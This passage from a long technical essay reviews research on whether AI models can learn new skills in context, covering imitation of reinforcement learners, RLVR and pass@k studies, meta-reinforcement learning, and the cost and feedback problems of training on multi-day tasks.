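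Laskin and colleagues did include harder tasks. In one, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible combinations of locations. The transformer had seen fewer than 2,000 of these in training and did nearly as well as possible on the rest. In another, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a maze using only images. But an agent could do well on the key and door task by remembering two squares instead of one, and the critic thought the same objection applied to all the experiments.

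The transformer needed less experience than the original learner, but this is also less impressive than it sounds. In Dark Room, a hundred copies of the original learner practised in parallel and shared what they learned, but each saved history came from only one copy. Each history therefore shows fast improvement that depended on the experience of all hundred copies. The transformer had also seen many other rooms, so it could have learned that there was a single hidden goal, whereas the original learners started from nothing. Under Chollet's definition, any comparison of the two has to account for this difference in priors.

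Another of the experiments gives better evidence that imitation can copy a way of learning. The player has 100 pulls on ten levers, some of which pay out more often than others. The teacher was a standard method that tries the lever with the highest value of

average reward so far + bonus

In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of pulls and *n* the number on that lever. After ten pulls, a lever that has averaged 0.6 over eight pulls scores 0.6 + 0.76 = 1.36. One that has averaged 0.5 over two pulls scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the teacher pulls that one next, because having fewer pulls gives it a larger bonus. During training, the odd-numbered levers were usually the good ones. In the test, the even-numbered levers were better, and the transformer still did nearly as well as the teacher, so it can't simply have memorised which levers to pull.

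But this method needs only the totals for each lever. A transformer can add those up in parallel, so the whole calculation fits easily into a few layers. The result shows that a model can copy a learning procedure by imitation when the procedure needs only a short chain of steps. Byrnes doesn't deny this, and the result doesn't test his claim about long chains. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate the same kind of teacher for 50 pulls and reported that it kept learning up to the hundredth. This goes a little beyond its training, but the task still needs only a short chain of steps.

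### Going beyond the teacher

A commenter offered two later systems as counterexamples to Byrnes. The first, GLA, learned from the histories of a reinforcement learner on a single task. Its researchers scrambled the inputs and relabelled the actions in many ways, which made it harder to memorise what to do. The commenter said GLA outperformed its teacher, citing a graph that covers 31 episodes. Byrnes suspected that the teacher had trained for much longer than the graph showed, so GLA had learned from much better play. The commenter conceded that he had misread the graph, though he still thought, less confidently, that GLA could learn different tasks. The second system, OmniRL, trained on randomly generated tasks and adapted to standard ones it had never seen. This is broader than finding a new square in the same room, but OmniRL didn't beat competent reinforcement learners trained directly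 on those tasks.

Byrnes compared such results to watching a friend play a video game. The friend needs an hour and 20 tries to beat a boss, mostly because he has to find its weak point. Someone who watched him then beats it on her second try. She has learned how to beat this boss, but her quick success doesn't show that she has become better at learning.

He therefore proposed cutting off the training histories well before the teacher reached its best play, then checking whether the imitator kept improving as the teacher would have. Laskin and colleagues trained their teachers until they stopped improving, so the transformer's training data included near-perfect play, and its final scores were slightly lower than the teachers'. In Breakout, for example, a deep Q network can eventually learn to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind the bricks. If every training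 history ended before a teacher had found the tunnel and the imitator later found it alone, the imitator would have copied some of the teacher's ability to learn.

A model that outscores the many teachers it imitates hasn't necessarily learned to learn. It can score higher by leaving out their random mistakes, without finding anything new. A failure wouldn't necessarily show that imitation can't work either, because an imitator whose context window holds only a few episodes can't use most of its own experience.

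Byrnes had read three papers in this field and found no case of an imitator discovering a strategy that its teacher hadn't used. He argued that this probably hadn't happened, because researchers would have put such a result at the centre of their paper. This is reasonable but indirect evidence, and it comes from small models on simple tasks. To test a language model in the same way, researchers could train it on records of research projects that all stop after the first month, have it work on a new project for several months, and check whether it was still building on its own discoveries after the first month.

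## Does reinforcement learning build general adaptability or more trained skills?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. In controlled experiments, it has also taught models to solve harder problems than before, provided the practice problems were only slightly too hard and the models already had the component skills. There is much less evidence that it helps with problems that need a new approach. Most published experiments use small open models, so they may understate the effects of RLVR at the largest companies.

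### Why a solution has to appear before training can reward it

RLVR makes the tokens in a model's successful attempts more likely, so it can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces at least occasionally. Suppose a problem is easy except for one unusual step, which the model takes in one attempt out of 100. A group of eight attempts has about an 8% chance of including a success, so one will appear fairly soon in training. Rare successes have a large effect in GRPO, a widely used version of RLVR, because it divides each attempt's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation. A single success among eight attempts gets a score of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would get only +1.

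If the problem needs three such steps, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the model will solve it about once in a million attempts. Even a thousand groups of eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a success, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model therefore learns least from the problems it most needs to learn from.

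Easier problems can help with this. If the model practises on problems that each need only one of the steps, and its probability of producing each step rises to 1/2, it will produce all three together in one attempt out of eight. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR can create new abilities by improving steps a model can already do until it can combine them into new solutions. By this account, the difference between bringing out an ability and creating one is partly a matter of degree, because the original probability of producing the full solution was tiny but not zero.

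### Three views of what RLVR adds

Commenters on Greenblatt's post disagreed about what RLVR does. One thought that pretraining supplies the components of intelligence but connects them badly, since predicting text well isn't the same as reasoning well. In this view, RLVR rearranges the components so that they work better. If that is all RLVR does, a base model (one that has only had pretraining) should be able to solve the same problems as the trained model, given enough attempts.

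Another commenter argued that RLVR trains crystallized intelligence that looks like fluid intelligence in use. A model that has practised a lot of competition mathematics can solve new competition problems, and its ability in that area is real. On topics that this training didn't cover, the model has only the weaker ability it got from pretraining. If so, developers could make models more adaptable only by covering more topics or by finding a way to train on new ones as they come up.

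The most optimistic view is that RLVR teaches general habits, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking results and switching methods when one isn't working. Almost any task with a checkable answer rewards these habits, so practice in mathematics should also help in areas the training didn't cover. The three views can overlap. For example, a model might have learned from text to check its work, and RLVR might only have taught it to do so more often.

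### Can the base model already solve the same problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RLVR-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is a rough measure of what the model can solve at all. The researchers tested models with 7 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, and also ran tests on programming and problems with images.

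The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. The results for a 7-billion-weight model on its training problems show both effects:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On similar problems that weren't in the training set, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another comparison, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

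With hundreds of attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. The base model had found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was similar in programming, where it's very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

The trained models probably solved fewer problems because their attempts had become more alike. If a problem can be solved only by a method that rarely works on other problems, training on those other problems will make the model try that method less often. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the trained model still did worse when the researchers made its output as random as the base model's.

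These results are good evidence against the idea that this kind of training gives models fundamentally new ways to reason. But pass@256 is a lenient measure. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts, on average, has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raised its success rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2 would hardly change pass@256 but would make the model much more useful. Without a checker, it would be hard to pick out the base model's one correct answer from the 49 wrong ones, and a person who solved unfamiliar problems only once in 50 tries wouldn't seem very intelligent.

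Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which tokens account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. In their main comparison, training raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-weight model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at only about 4% of tokens. This raised accuracy to 18.4% and so recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%.

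So the base model could already write most of the reasoning if something else made a few choices for it. But each of those choices affects everything the base model writes afterwards, and answers with the borrowed tokens were nearly twice as long as the base model's own. Inserting words like "Wait" according to fixed rules didn't reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Nor did a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. RLVR seems to have taught the model what to do at particular points in its reasoning, not just to repeat the answers it was already likely to give.

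Studies of what changes inside the network reach different conclusions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model favours, and barely changes its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. The paper interprets these as new reasoning behaviours created by RLVR. They could also be existing features that the model began to use for reasoning, so this is weaker evidence of new abilities than solving new problems would be.

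### When does training extend what a model can solve?

Nobody knows exactly what commercial base models have learned, which makes it hard to tell whether an ability is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. A typical problem gives facts about the animals in several zoos and asks for a number that takes several calculations to find. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

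RLVR improved pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems in the pretraining range, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But when the models practised on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which they could solve only occasionally, pass@128 improved on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model had almost never solved the longer ones. The gain reached 42 points, and it disappeared when the practice problems were much too easy or much too hard.

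This may explain much of the disagreement. Ordinary mathematics and programming problems are common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning can add little to what a base model already solves when given hundreds of attempts. Artificial tasks leave more room for improvement. The finding also fits the three-step example, where practice on problems the model can already solve lets it solve harder ones.

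The same study found a limit on transfer to new settings, such as from the zoo problems to the same kind of calculation in a story about schools. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, RLVR didn't carry the skill over, even though half of the practice problems used that setting. With 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations. This supports the view that RLVR can combine and extend skills but needs a starting point from pretraining. A model with only 100 million weights may need more pretraining on the new setting than a frontier model would.

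Other experiments suggest that models may need to have seen skills combined before they can combine more of them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models practised chains of three to five small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. They improved a lot if earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but otherwise they didn't improve at all, even though they could solve the separate parts. According to the paper, earlier work had found that RLVR could teach models to combine skills they already had. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a 4-billion-weight model trained on two-part problems scored 69% on three-part problems, while one trained on single problems scored 40%.

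A longer chain still uses a familiar way of combining steps. *OMEGA* (2025) tested whether RLVR would help models combine different mathematical skills or find a new strategy. Training worked well on the separate skills, often bringing accuracy above 69%, but gave limited gains when a problem needed two of them together. Training made no difference on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems where the usual method failed and the model needed a different one. This is some of the best evidence that the gains are tied to the trained skills, although the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

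Another way to get past the limit is to show the model something new. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then used RLVR to reinforce what they had learned, and repeated this for three rounds. On average across five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the original models couldn't solve in 256 attempts, the models trained this way solved 226, but they could no longer solve about 38 that the original models had solved. The results of ordinary RLVR varied widely. One model's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, while another model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 53.3% to 36.7%.

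This method can add abilities, but the teacher supplied the ideas the model was missing. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k at every number of attempts they tested. The most capable models may have no stronger model to learn from, so they would have to find new strategies themselves or learn them from people.

### A planning puzzle in disguise

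Blocksworld is an old planning puzzle in which the player moves blocks one at a time to reach a target arrangement. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with the same rules but unrelated words. For example, "pick up" might become "attack", and a block that sits on another is said to "crave" it. To solve the puzzle, a model has to ignore the usual meanings of these words and work from the rules.

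One study tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. In the main test, it solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles and 35% of the disguised ones. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a standard instruction-following model of the same size, solved 38% of the ordinary puzzles and none of the disguised ones. QwQ wrote about 16,000 tokens of reasoning per disguised puzzle, compared with 3,600 per ordinary puzzle.

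QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of replacements, depending on the words chosen. It did worst when the words suggested another sensible activity, such as planting and harvesting. It recognised one set, made of random strings, as Blocksworld and solved those puzzles with much less reasoning, so its training data had probably included something similar. The researchers left that set out of their study of the model's internal representations.

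For the other sets, they recorded the network's activations whenever an action was mentioned. As the reasoning went on, the activations for "attack" became more like those for whatever word meant "pick up" in the other disguises. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model moved from examining single actions to building plans.

To check whether the change helped, the researchers took representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in attempts at other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to 10 points for some disguises, though the average gain was smaller. Random noise in the early layers also helped, possibly because it disrupted the words' usual meanings. In the later layers, the real representations worked better than noise.

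This looks like fluid intelligence, but reinforcement learning may not have created it. When Kharlapenko and colleagues had QwQ's base model read the same reasoning, its representations changed in almost the same way, only slightly more slowly. The base model could adapt to the new meanings, but it wouldn't have written the reasoning that helped it adapt. Lepori and colleagues found that models often form a good internal representation of a new pattern and then fail to use it, and long reasoning may help models use these representations. If so, RLVR brought out an ability from pretraining by teaching a general habit of long reasoning. This would support parts of two of the commenters' views, but Kharlapenko and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of puzzle.

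### Unfamiliar programming languages

*General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could use familiar algorithms in two obscure programming languages. One, often called BF, has only eight commands, each a single character. To print the letter K, whose character code is 75, a program might add ten to a memory cell seven times, add five more, and print the cell. In the other, Befunge, programs sit on a grid and can run in any of four directions. Each prompt included the full rules of the language and examples with explanations.

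Six models averaged 12% on tasks in BF and 29% on tasks in Befunge, two unusual programming languages. OpenAI's o1, the only one with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, did much better than the others in BF. It printed two-letter words correctly 65.5% of the time but sorted five-item lists correctly only 1% of the time. In Befunge it had no clear advantage. With ten examples in the prompt, it printed words correctly 93% of the time, compared with 100% for GPT-4o, and it never wrote a working program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers. The benefit of reinforcement learning seems to have carried over to BF but not to Befunge.

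The results are also old, since o1 came out in 2024, and newer models may do much better. Repeating the test would require newly invented languages, because a developer could easily have generated practice problems in BF and Befunge since then.

### Starting with rewards instead of text

Han and colleagues argue that the order of training is part of the problem. A model that starts by predicting text can learn surface patterns, such as an equals sign usually following "5 + 3", without learning to add. They think this may leave it with a way of reasoning that later reinforcement learning can't easily change. They propose reward-based pretraining, in which a model learns to reason by trial and error from the start. The model would have a small context window and a separate memory for facts, to make it rely less on accidental patterns in long texts.

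Their main precedent is DeepMind's work on the board game Go. AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, while AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger. But AlphaZero differed in other ways, so they ran their own comparison on a 9-by-9 board. A network trained only by reinforcement learning won every game against one trained to imitate the top 100 players. It also won 66% of its games against a network that first imitated those players and then went through reinforcement learning with a mild penalty for moving away from what it had learned by imitation. It won 92% when that penalty was stricter.

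Han and colleagues expect that, without the penalty and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same standard of play. They say that language models need such a penalty to keep them from producing gibberish that still earns reward. When a program checks the final answer, though, developers can often do without it. Yue and colleagues removed it from their main comparison of training methods and still found that pass@256 mostly failed to improve. In a separate test, adding a small penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. So the penalty can make the narrowing worse, but it isn't the only cause.

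Learning from scratch is also much easier in Go than in language. A beginner playing against itself wins about half its games, so it always has something to learn from. A language model with random weights chooses from about 40,000 tokens at each step, so it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols, gradually making them harder, and then moving on to ordinary language. With ten symbols and a three-symbol answer, a random model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, which is often enough to start learning.

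It's unclear whether reasoning learned this way would carry over to language. The model that Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich trained on random programs learned to predict Wikipedia text to some extent, so training without language can produce something useful for language. But that model learned by prediction, and predicting text is very different from reasoning about it.

### Rewarding improvement across attempts

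The RLVR described so far scores each attempt separately, and the model starts each one with no memory of the others. Training therefore doesn't reward using one attempt to gather information that would help with the next. Meta-reinforcement learning rewards this by giving the model several attempts at the same unfamiliar task, keeping the earlier ones in its context window, and basing the reward on all of them together.

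This creates two loops. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the model improves by using what it learned from earlier attempts. In the outer loop, training adjusts the weights to favour whatever way of learning earned the most total reward across many different tasks.

Suppose a room has ten buttons, and only one opens the door, which earns a reward of 1. The right button is different in every room. In each attempt, the model can either press a button or read a sign that says which one is right. If it gets only one attempt, pressing a button at random earns 0.1 on average and reading the sign earns nothing, so training teaches it not to read signs. If it gets three attempts in the same room and the rewards add up, guessing, avoiding buttons that failed and repeating one that worked earns 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 on average. Reading the sign first earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so training now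 teaches it to explore.

Unlike a model that imitates another learner, a model trained this way could discover a better way of learning than any teacher has shown it. But training can only reward behaviour the model has tried. If it never reads a sign, it can't learn that signs are useful. Pretraining should help, because a model that has read a lot of text will at least sometimes try reading the sign.

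How far the result transfers depends on how varied the tasks are. If every room has a sign, the model only needs to learn to read signs, much as the agent in Dark Room only needed to remember a square. If some rooms have misleading signs and others need an experiment, it will have to learn more general ways to find things out. In *OMEGA*, skills trained separately often didn't combine even within mathematics, which is a reason for caution about transfer. But that training rewarded right answers to single problems, not learning over several attempts.

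Some reinforcement learning already works partly like this. When a coding model runs a program, reads the error message and tries again before getting a single reward, training favours attempts that make good use of the error. The methods that Yue and colleagues tested instead score a single response, which the model can't revise after feedback. The researchers suggest that longer interaction with an environment might produce new strategies, so their results may not apply to models trained as agents. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on invented games, that training was also a form of meta-reinforcement learning, and what the model learned carried over at least to the private ARC-AGI-3 games.

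In all these cases, the model's weights stay fixed while it adapts, so Byrnes's objection still applies. Outer-loop training could test it by gradually giving models more attempts and tasks that take longer to learn. But each reward would then depend on a whole series of attempts, which is practical when they last minutes but takes a great deal of compute and time when they last weeks.

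## Can training reach tasks that last for days?

The longest training episodes that developers have described in 2026 last for hours, so on the public evidence, no model has yet learned from tasks that take it days. Long episodes are expensive and give little feedback, though developers have partial remedies for both problems. Models can also complete longer tasks than they practised on, but a model can succeed at a long task without learning much while doing it.

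### How long are training episodes?

Training episodes have quickly become longer. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an Interconnects essay from around mid-2025, Nathan Lambert put them at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens for mathematics and programming. People were already discussing episodes of 1 million to 100 million tokens, but he thought training on whole projects would require major discoveries and better infrastructure.

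A year or so later, *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) described how Alibaba trained its Qwen 3.8 model to build entire software projects from written descriptions. An attempt used about 700,000 tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote. The model made 16 attempts at each project, and for 61% of projects the longest attempt ran for at least four hours. Many of these stopped only because they reached a time limit. Attempts by a smaller model, Qwen 3.6, lasted 1.93 hours on average.

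Other published episodes are shorter. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce the results of AI research papers, which can take more than 12 hours. They considered it infeasible to train on complete attempts, so they cut attempts off after a couple of hours and gradually extended the limit. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model whose maximum answer length rose from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. An episode can also last for hours without containing much work. The training setup in *VSearcher* (2026), for a model that searches the web, allowed two and a half hours but only 30,000 tokens. It needed the time mainly because so many attempts ran at once that each one was slow.

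These figures come from developers who chose to publish them. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in October 2025 that the major labs don't usually say how long their episodes are, so some companies may train on longer ones. Models and people also work at different speeds. A programmer could easily need several days to build one of Alibaba's projects, so models may already be practising tasks that take people days.

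### What does a long episode cost?

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) explains why long episodes provide so little information. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit on average, and only if the model is equally likely to pass or fail. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, the average is 0.47 bits. An episode of 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens yields at most a millionth of a bit per token. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits.

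Ord points out that these are upper limits, and that some bits are worth more than others. Knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. Alibaba's results support this. Each of the 48 updates used 16 attempts at each of 32 projects, for a total of 24,576 attempts. If each attempt had been graded only as pass or fail, the results would have carried at most 24,576 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, though the real rewards included partial scores and could have carried more. Yet those updates raised Qwen 3.8's score on a test of building software projects from 52.5% to 58.5%.

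A few kilobytes of information may be enough to make a model use its existing abilities more reliably, but it's much less clear that they could create a new way of learning. Ord suspects that training with so little information produces deep skill in the areas it covers but few unplanned abilities of the kind that came from pretraining. He cites DeepMind's early Atari systems, in which training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

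The result also doesn't show which decisions caused it. Suppose a model picks a good design on the first day of a project and deletes an important file on the third. The project fails, and training makes both decisions less likely. Microsoft AI, for example, applies the result equally to every token the model wrote. Training should eventually favor the good design, because it will be more common in successes than in failures, but this can take many attempts.

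In *Scaling to Long Horizons*, a talk about their work at the London company General Reasoning, Taylor and Taylor (2026) said that the random variation in each update grows with the length of the episode. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, argues more cautiously that no universal rule based on length alone describes the variation. It also mentions an experiment in which models given only a final reward settled into safe, repetitive behaviour.

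Long episodes also slow training. If every update has to wait for a three-day episode to finish, 1,000 updates take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. Running more attempts in parallel would make each update more reliable but wouldn't shorten the wait.

This is close to a worst case, because developers can keep updating the model while long attempts are still running. Each attempt then comes from an outdated version of the model by the time it finishes, but Taylor and Taylor find that a lag of up to eight updates is normally acceptable. If eight updates happen during each three-day episode, 1,000 updates take about 375 days. Microsoft AI accepts a lag of up to 40 small updates, which would reduce this to 75 days. Both companies set these limits for much shorter episodes, however. Training may also need far fewer than 1,000 updates. Alibaba used only 48, which would take 144 days even if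 each one waited for a new three-day episode.

The computing bill for training on three-day tasks would be large but might be affordable. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, a model writes about 13 million tokens in three days. With 512 attempts per update, 1,000 updates would take about 6.6 trillion tokens, compared with the 30 trillion used in Microsoft AI's pretraining run. But if each attempt were graded only as a pass or a fail, the results of all 512,000 attempts would contain at most 64 kilobytes of information.

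### Feedback before the end

The most direct remedy is to reward partial progress. Alibaba's software tested whatever code the model had written, even when an attempt ran out of time, so an unfinished project could still earn partial credit. Liu and colleagues had another AI model mark each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. Such a score can carry more than one bit of information, although Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from it.

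A bigger problem is that someone has to know in advance what counts as progress. An AI system wrote Liu and colleagues' lists by reading the finished papers and their authors' code. Nobody can do this for research that hasn't happened yet. A developer could guess the milestones, but might then penalise a model that found a better route.

Another remedy is a value model, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Suppose it gives a project a 30% chance of success, then raises the estimate to 45% after the main model finds a flaw in its design. The training program can reward the discovery without waiting for the project to end. The deep Q network that learned to play Breakout used its own estimates in a similar way.

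Taylor and Taylor favour this approach for long tasks. It requires training two models instead of one, and any mistakes in the value model's estimates become mistakes in the rewards. The value model would also need some fluid intelligence to judge progress in an unfamiliar field. This may not rule the approach out, since recognising a promising result is often easier than producing one.

Developers can also train on segments of a long attempt. Liu and colleagues cut each attempt into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window, and put the paper being reproduced at the start of every piece. They first trained their model to imitate long attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised its average score on reproducing papers from 38.6 to 55.9. Reinforcement learning with gradually longer time limits then raised it to 62.6. So most of the improvement came from imitation, and the finished model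 still scored below Claude's 69.8. An early mistake and its correction may also end up in different pieces, as with a notebook divided up for pretraining.

*SERO* (2026) describes a method that saves a copy of the simulated environment at every step, so training can return to a particular decision and continue from there without repeating the earlier steps. This would be very useful for a three-day task, but it only works if the software can copy the environment's entire state. Alibaba's training system had no general way to pause and resume an attempt, and a laboratory experiment can't be returned to an earlier state.

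### Can a model practise on short tasks and keep improving on long ones?

Perhaps the most promising remedy is to train on short stretches of work in a way that prepares the model for much longer ones. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, tried this with a 4-billion-parameter model. The model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens, then summarises its progress in a paragraph or two. The software deletes the reasoning and starts a new round, in which the model sees only the problem and the summary. Every round is about as long as the last, so the model never handles a longer context than it did in training.

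During training, the software ran three rounds per problem and rewarded the model for reaching the right answer from a summary. It also saved the summaries and later used them as starting points, so the model could practise on later and later rounds without repeating the earlier ones.

On problems from a November 2025 mathematics competition, the trained model's accuracy rose from about 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000 (32 rounds). Both the procedure and the training contributed to this improvement. The original model scored 39.8% in a single round and 56.7% over 12 rounds of the procedure, while the trained model scored 66.3% over the same 12 rounds. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, scored 60.2% with the procedure.

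The benefit also carried over to science, although all the training problems were mathematical. The trained model scored 34.1% on a set of science problems, compared with 29.5% for the original model using the same procedure. The extra rounds also did more than give the model additional chances to guess. Wu and colleagues tested both models on problems that the original had failed in all of 256 ordinary attempts. With 256,000 tokens per attempt, the trained model solved nearly 35% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 20% for the original.

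These results fit Greenblatt's expectation that a learner who had practised only on short projects could succeed at a much longer one. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The training rewards each round for its own answer, so a round spent exploring an idea for later use gets no reward unless it also produces the right answer. The training also doesn't directly teach the model to write better summaries, and it needs problems with checkable answers. The lack of direct training on summaries looks fixable. Taylor and Taylor propose training a model's summaries along with its work, and Alibaba's method already includes some of the model's summaries in training.

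A more basic limitation is that a competition problem never changes, and the model gets no new information from outside. In later rounds the model most often checked its previous answer, and it also tried other strategies. Both are useful in research, but a researcher also has to take in a month of experimental results, some of which change the question. Two paragraphs are enough to record where work on a competition problem stands, but probably not everything a researcher has learned by the fourth week.

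### Does reliability explain longer time horizons?

Short practice can also lengthen the tasks a model completes without making it any better at learning, because a small gain in reliability per step makes a big difference over a long task. If one failed step ruins a task and *p* is the success rate per step, the model completes half of all tasks that have

ln(1/2) / ln(*p*)

steps. This is about 13.5 steps when *p* is 95%, 69 when it is 99% and 693 when it is 99.9%. If each step takes a person ten minutes, the time horizon goes from a little over two hours to 11.5 hours and then to 115 hours, or nearly three weeks of full-time work. At no point does this imaginary model learn anything from the task. It doesn't even have to make fewer mistakes, as long as it notices them. A model that slips on 5% of steps but catches and fixes four out of five slips has an effective success rate of 99%.

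In practice, training on short tasks may be part of how models learn to do longer ones. OpenAI said that it trained Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports, with the same methods as its reasoning model o1. Lambert inferred that the training had made the model more robust at the individual tasks within a report, and attributed the rest of its ability to prompting and longer running times. Lambert was guessing from a short description, and Alibaba's newer method does reward the finished project. But Microsoft AI also found that including single-answer mathematics and science problems in training improved its model's performance on programming and tool-use tasks with many steps.

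METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has measured how fast time horizons are growing. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, or at least two working days for a person.

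That figure is a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. In March it corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. The January figures implied a doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, 16 hours would grow to a month of work (about 170 hours) in roughly ten months. METR would need longer tasks to confirm that the trend had continued.

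Better reliability alone could account for this growth. The time horizon grew by a factor of about 270, from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours. In the simple calculation, a model that once failed half of all 3.5-minute pieces of work would now have to fail only about one in 400. That's a big improvement, but it's plausible for a model that knows more and checks its work. The growth could also come from a model that understands an unfamiliar codebase better as it works, and a time horizon can't distinguish between these explanations.

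The timing of failures would be more informative. If a model only has to avoid slips, and the steps don't get harder, it should fail at a steady rate throughout a task. A model that learns as it works should fail less often as the task goes on, and one that loses track of its earlier work should fail more often. Researchers would have to compare steps of similar difficulty, since the last part of a project is often the hardest.

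### Days of work and days of learning

Some tasks take days because there is a lot to do, and others because there is a lot to learn. One way to tell them apart is to change workers partway through. Suppose a skilled programmer spends four days on a five-day task, then hands it to an equally skilled colleague with a page of notes. If the colleague finishes it in a day, the task involved a lot of work but little learning that the notes couldn't pass on. If he needs three days to catch up, much of the first programmer's time went into learning.

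Researchers could run the same test on a model by giving a fresh copy a page of notes, starting it on the last part of a task, and comparing it with a copy that had worked on the task from the beginning. If the experienced copy did much better, it must have learned something useful that the notes left out. If the two did equally well on a task where people need time to catch up, the model probably hadn't learned much from its earlier work.

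The long tasks in published training probably require more work than learning. Alibaba's model gets a description of the software at the start, and Liu and colleagues' model gets the paper it has to reproduce. Much of the running time in such research tasks can also be spent waiting for experiments to finish. A newcomer could take over either task by reading the description and the existing code, though he might miss the reasons for some decisions. Longer episodes of this kind would teach a model to stay organised and recover from mistakes, but they might do much less to help it adapt over long periods.

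General Reasoning's KellyBench comes closer to testing that. An AI model has to build statistical models and use them to bet on a simulated season of Premier League football. It starts with £100,000 and can revise its methods as results come in. In Taylor and Taylor's evaluation, every leading AI model tested lost money on average. This is only weak evidence of poor adaptation, because betting odds already reflect what other people know, and most people would probably lose money too. But tasks like this could be useful for training, since a simulator can run through a year of matches as fast as the model can place its bets.

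But simulation can't shorten the thinking. Taylor and Taylor guess that Andrew Wiles's years of work on Fermat's Last Theorem, including his reading, notes and private thought, would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Even 10 billion is about 14,000 times the length of one of Alibaba's episodes. No developer could afford to have a model practise on thousands of attempts that long, so the model would have to train on shorter problems and learn the rest during the project, as Wiles did.

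## Would models that change their weights during use learn as people do?

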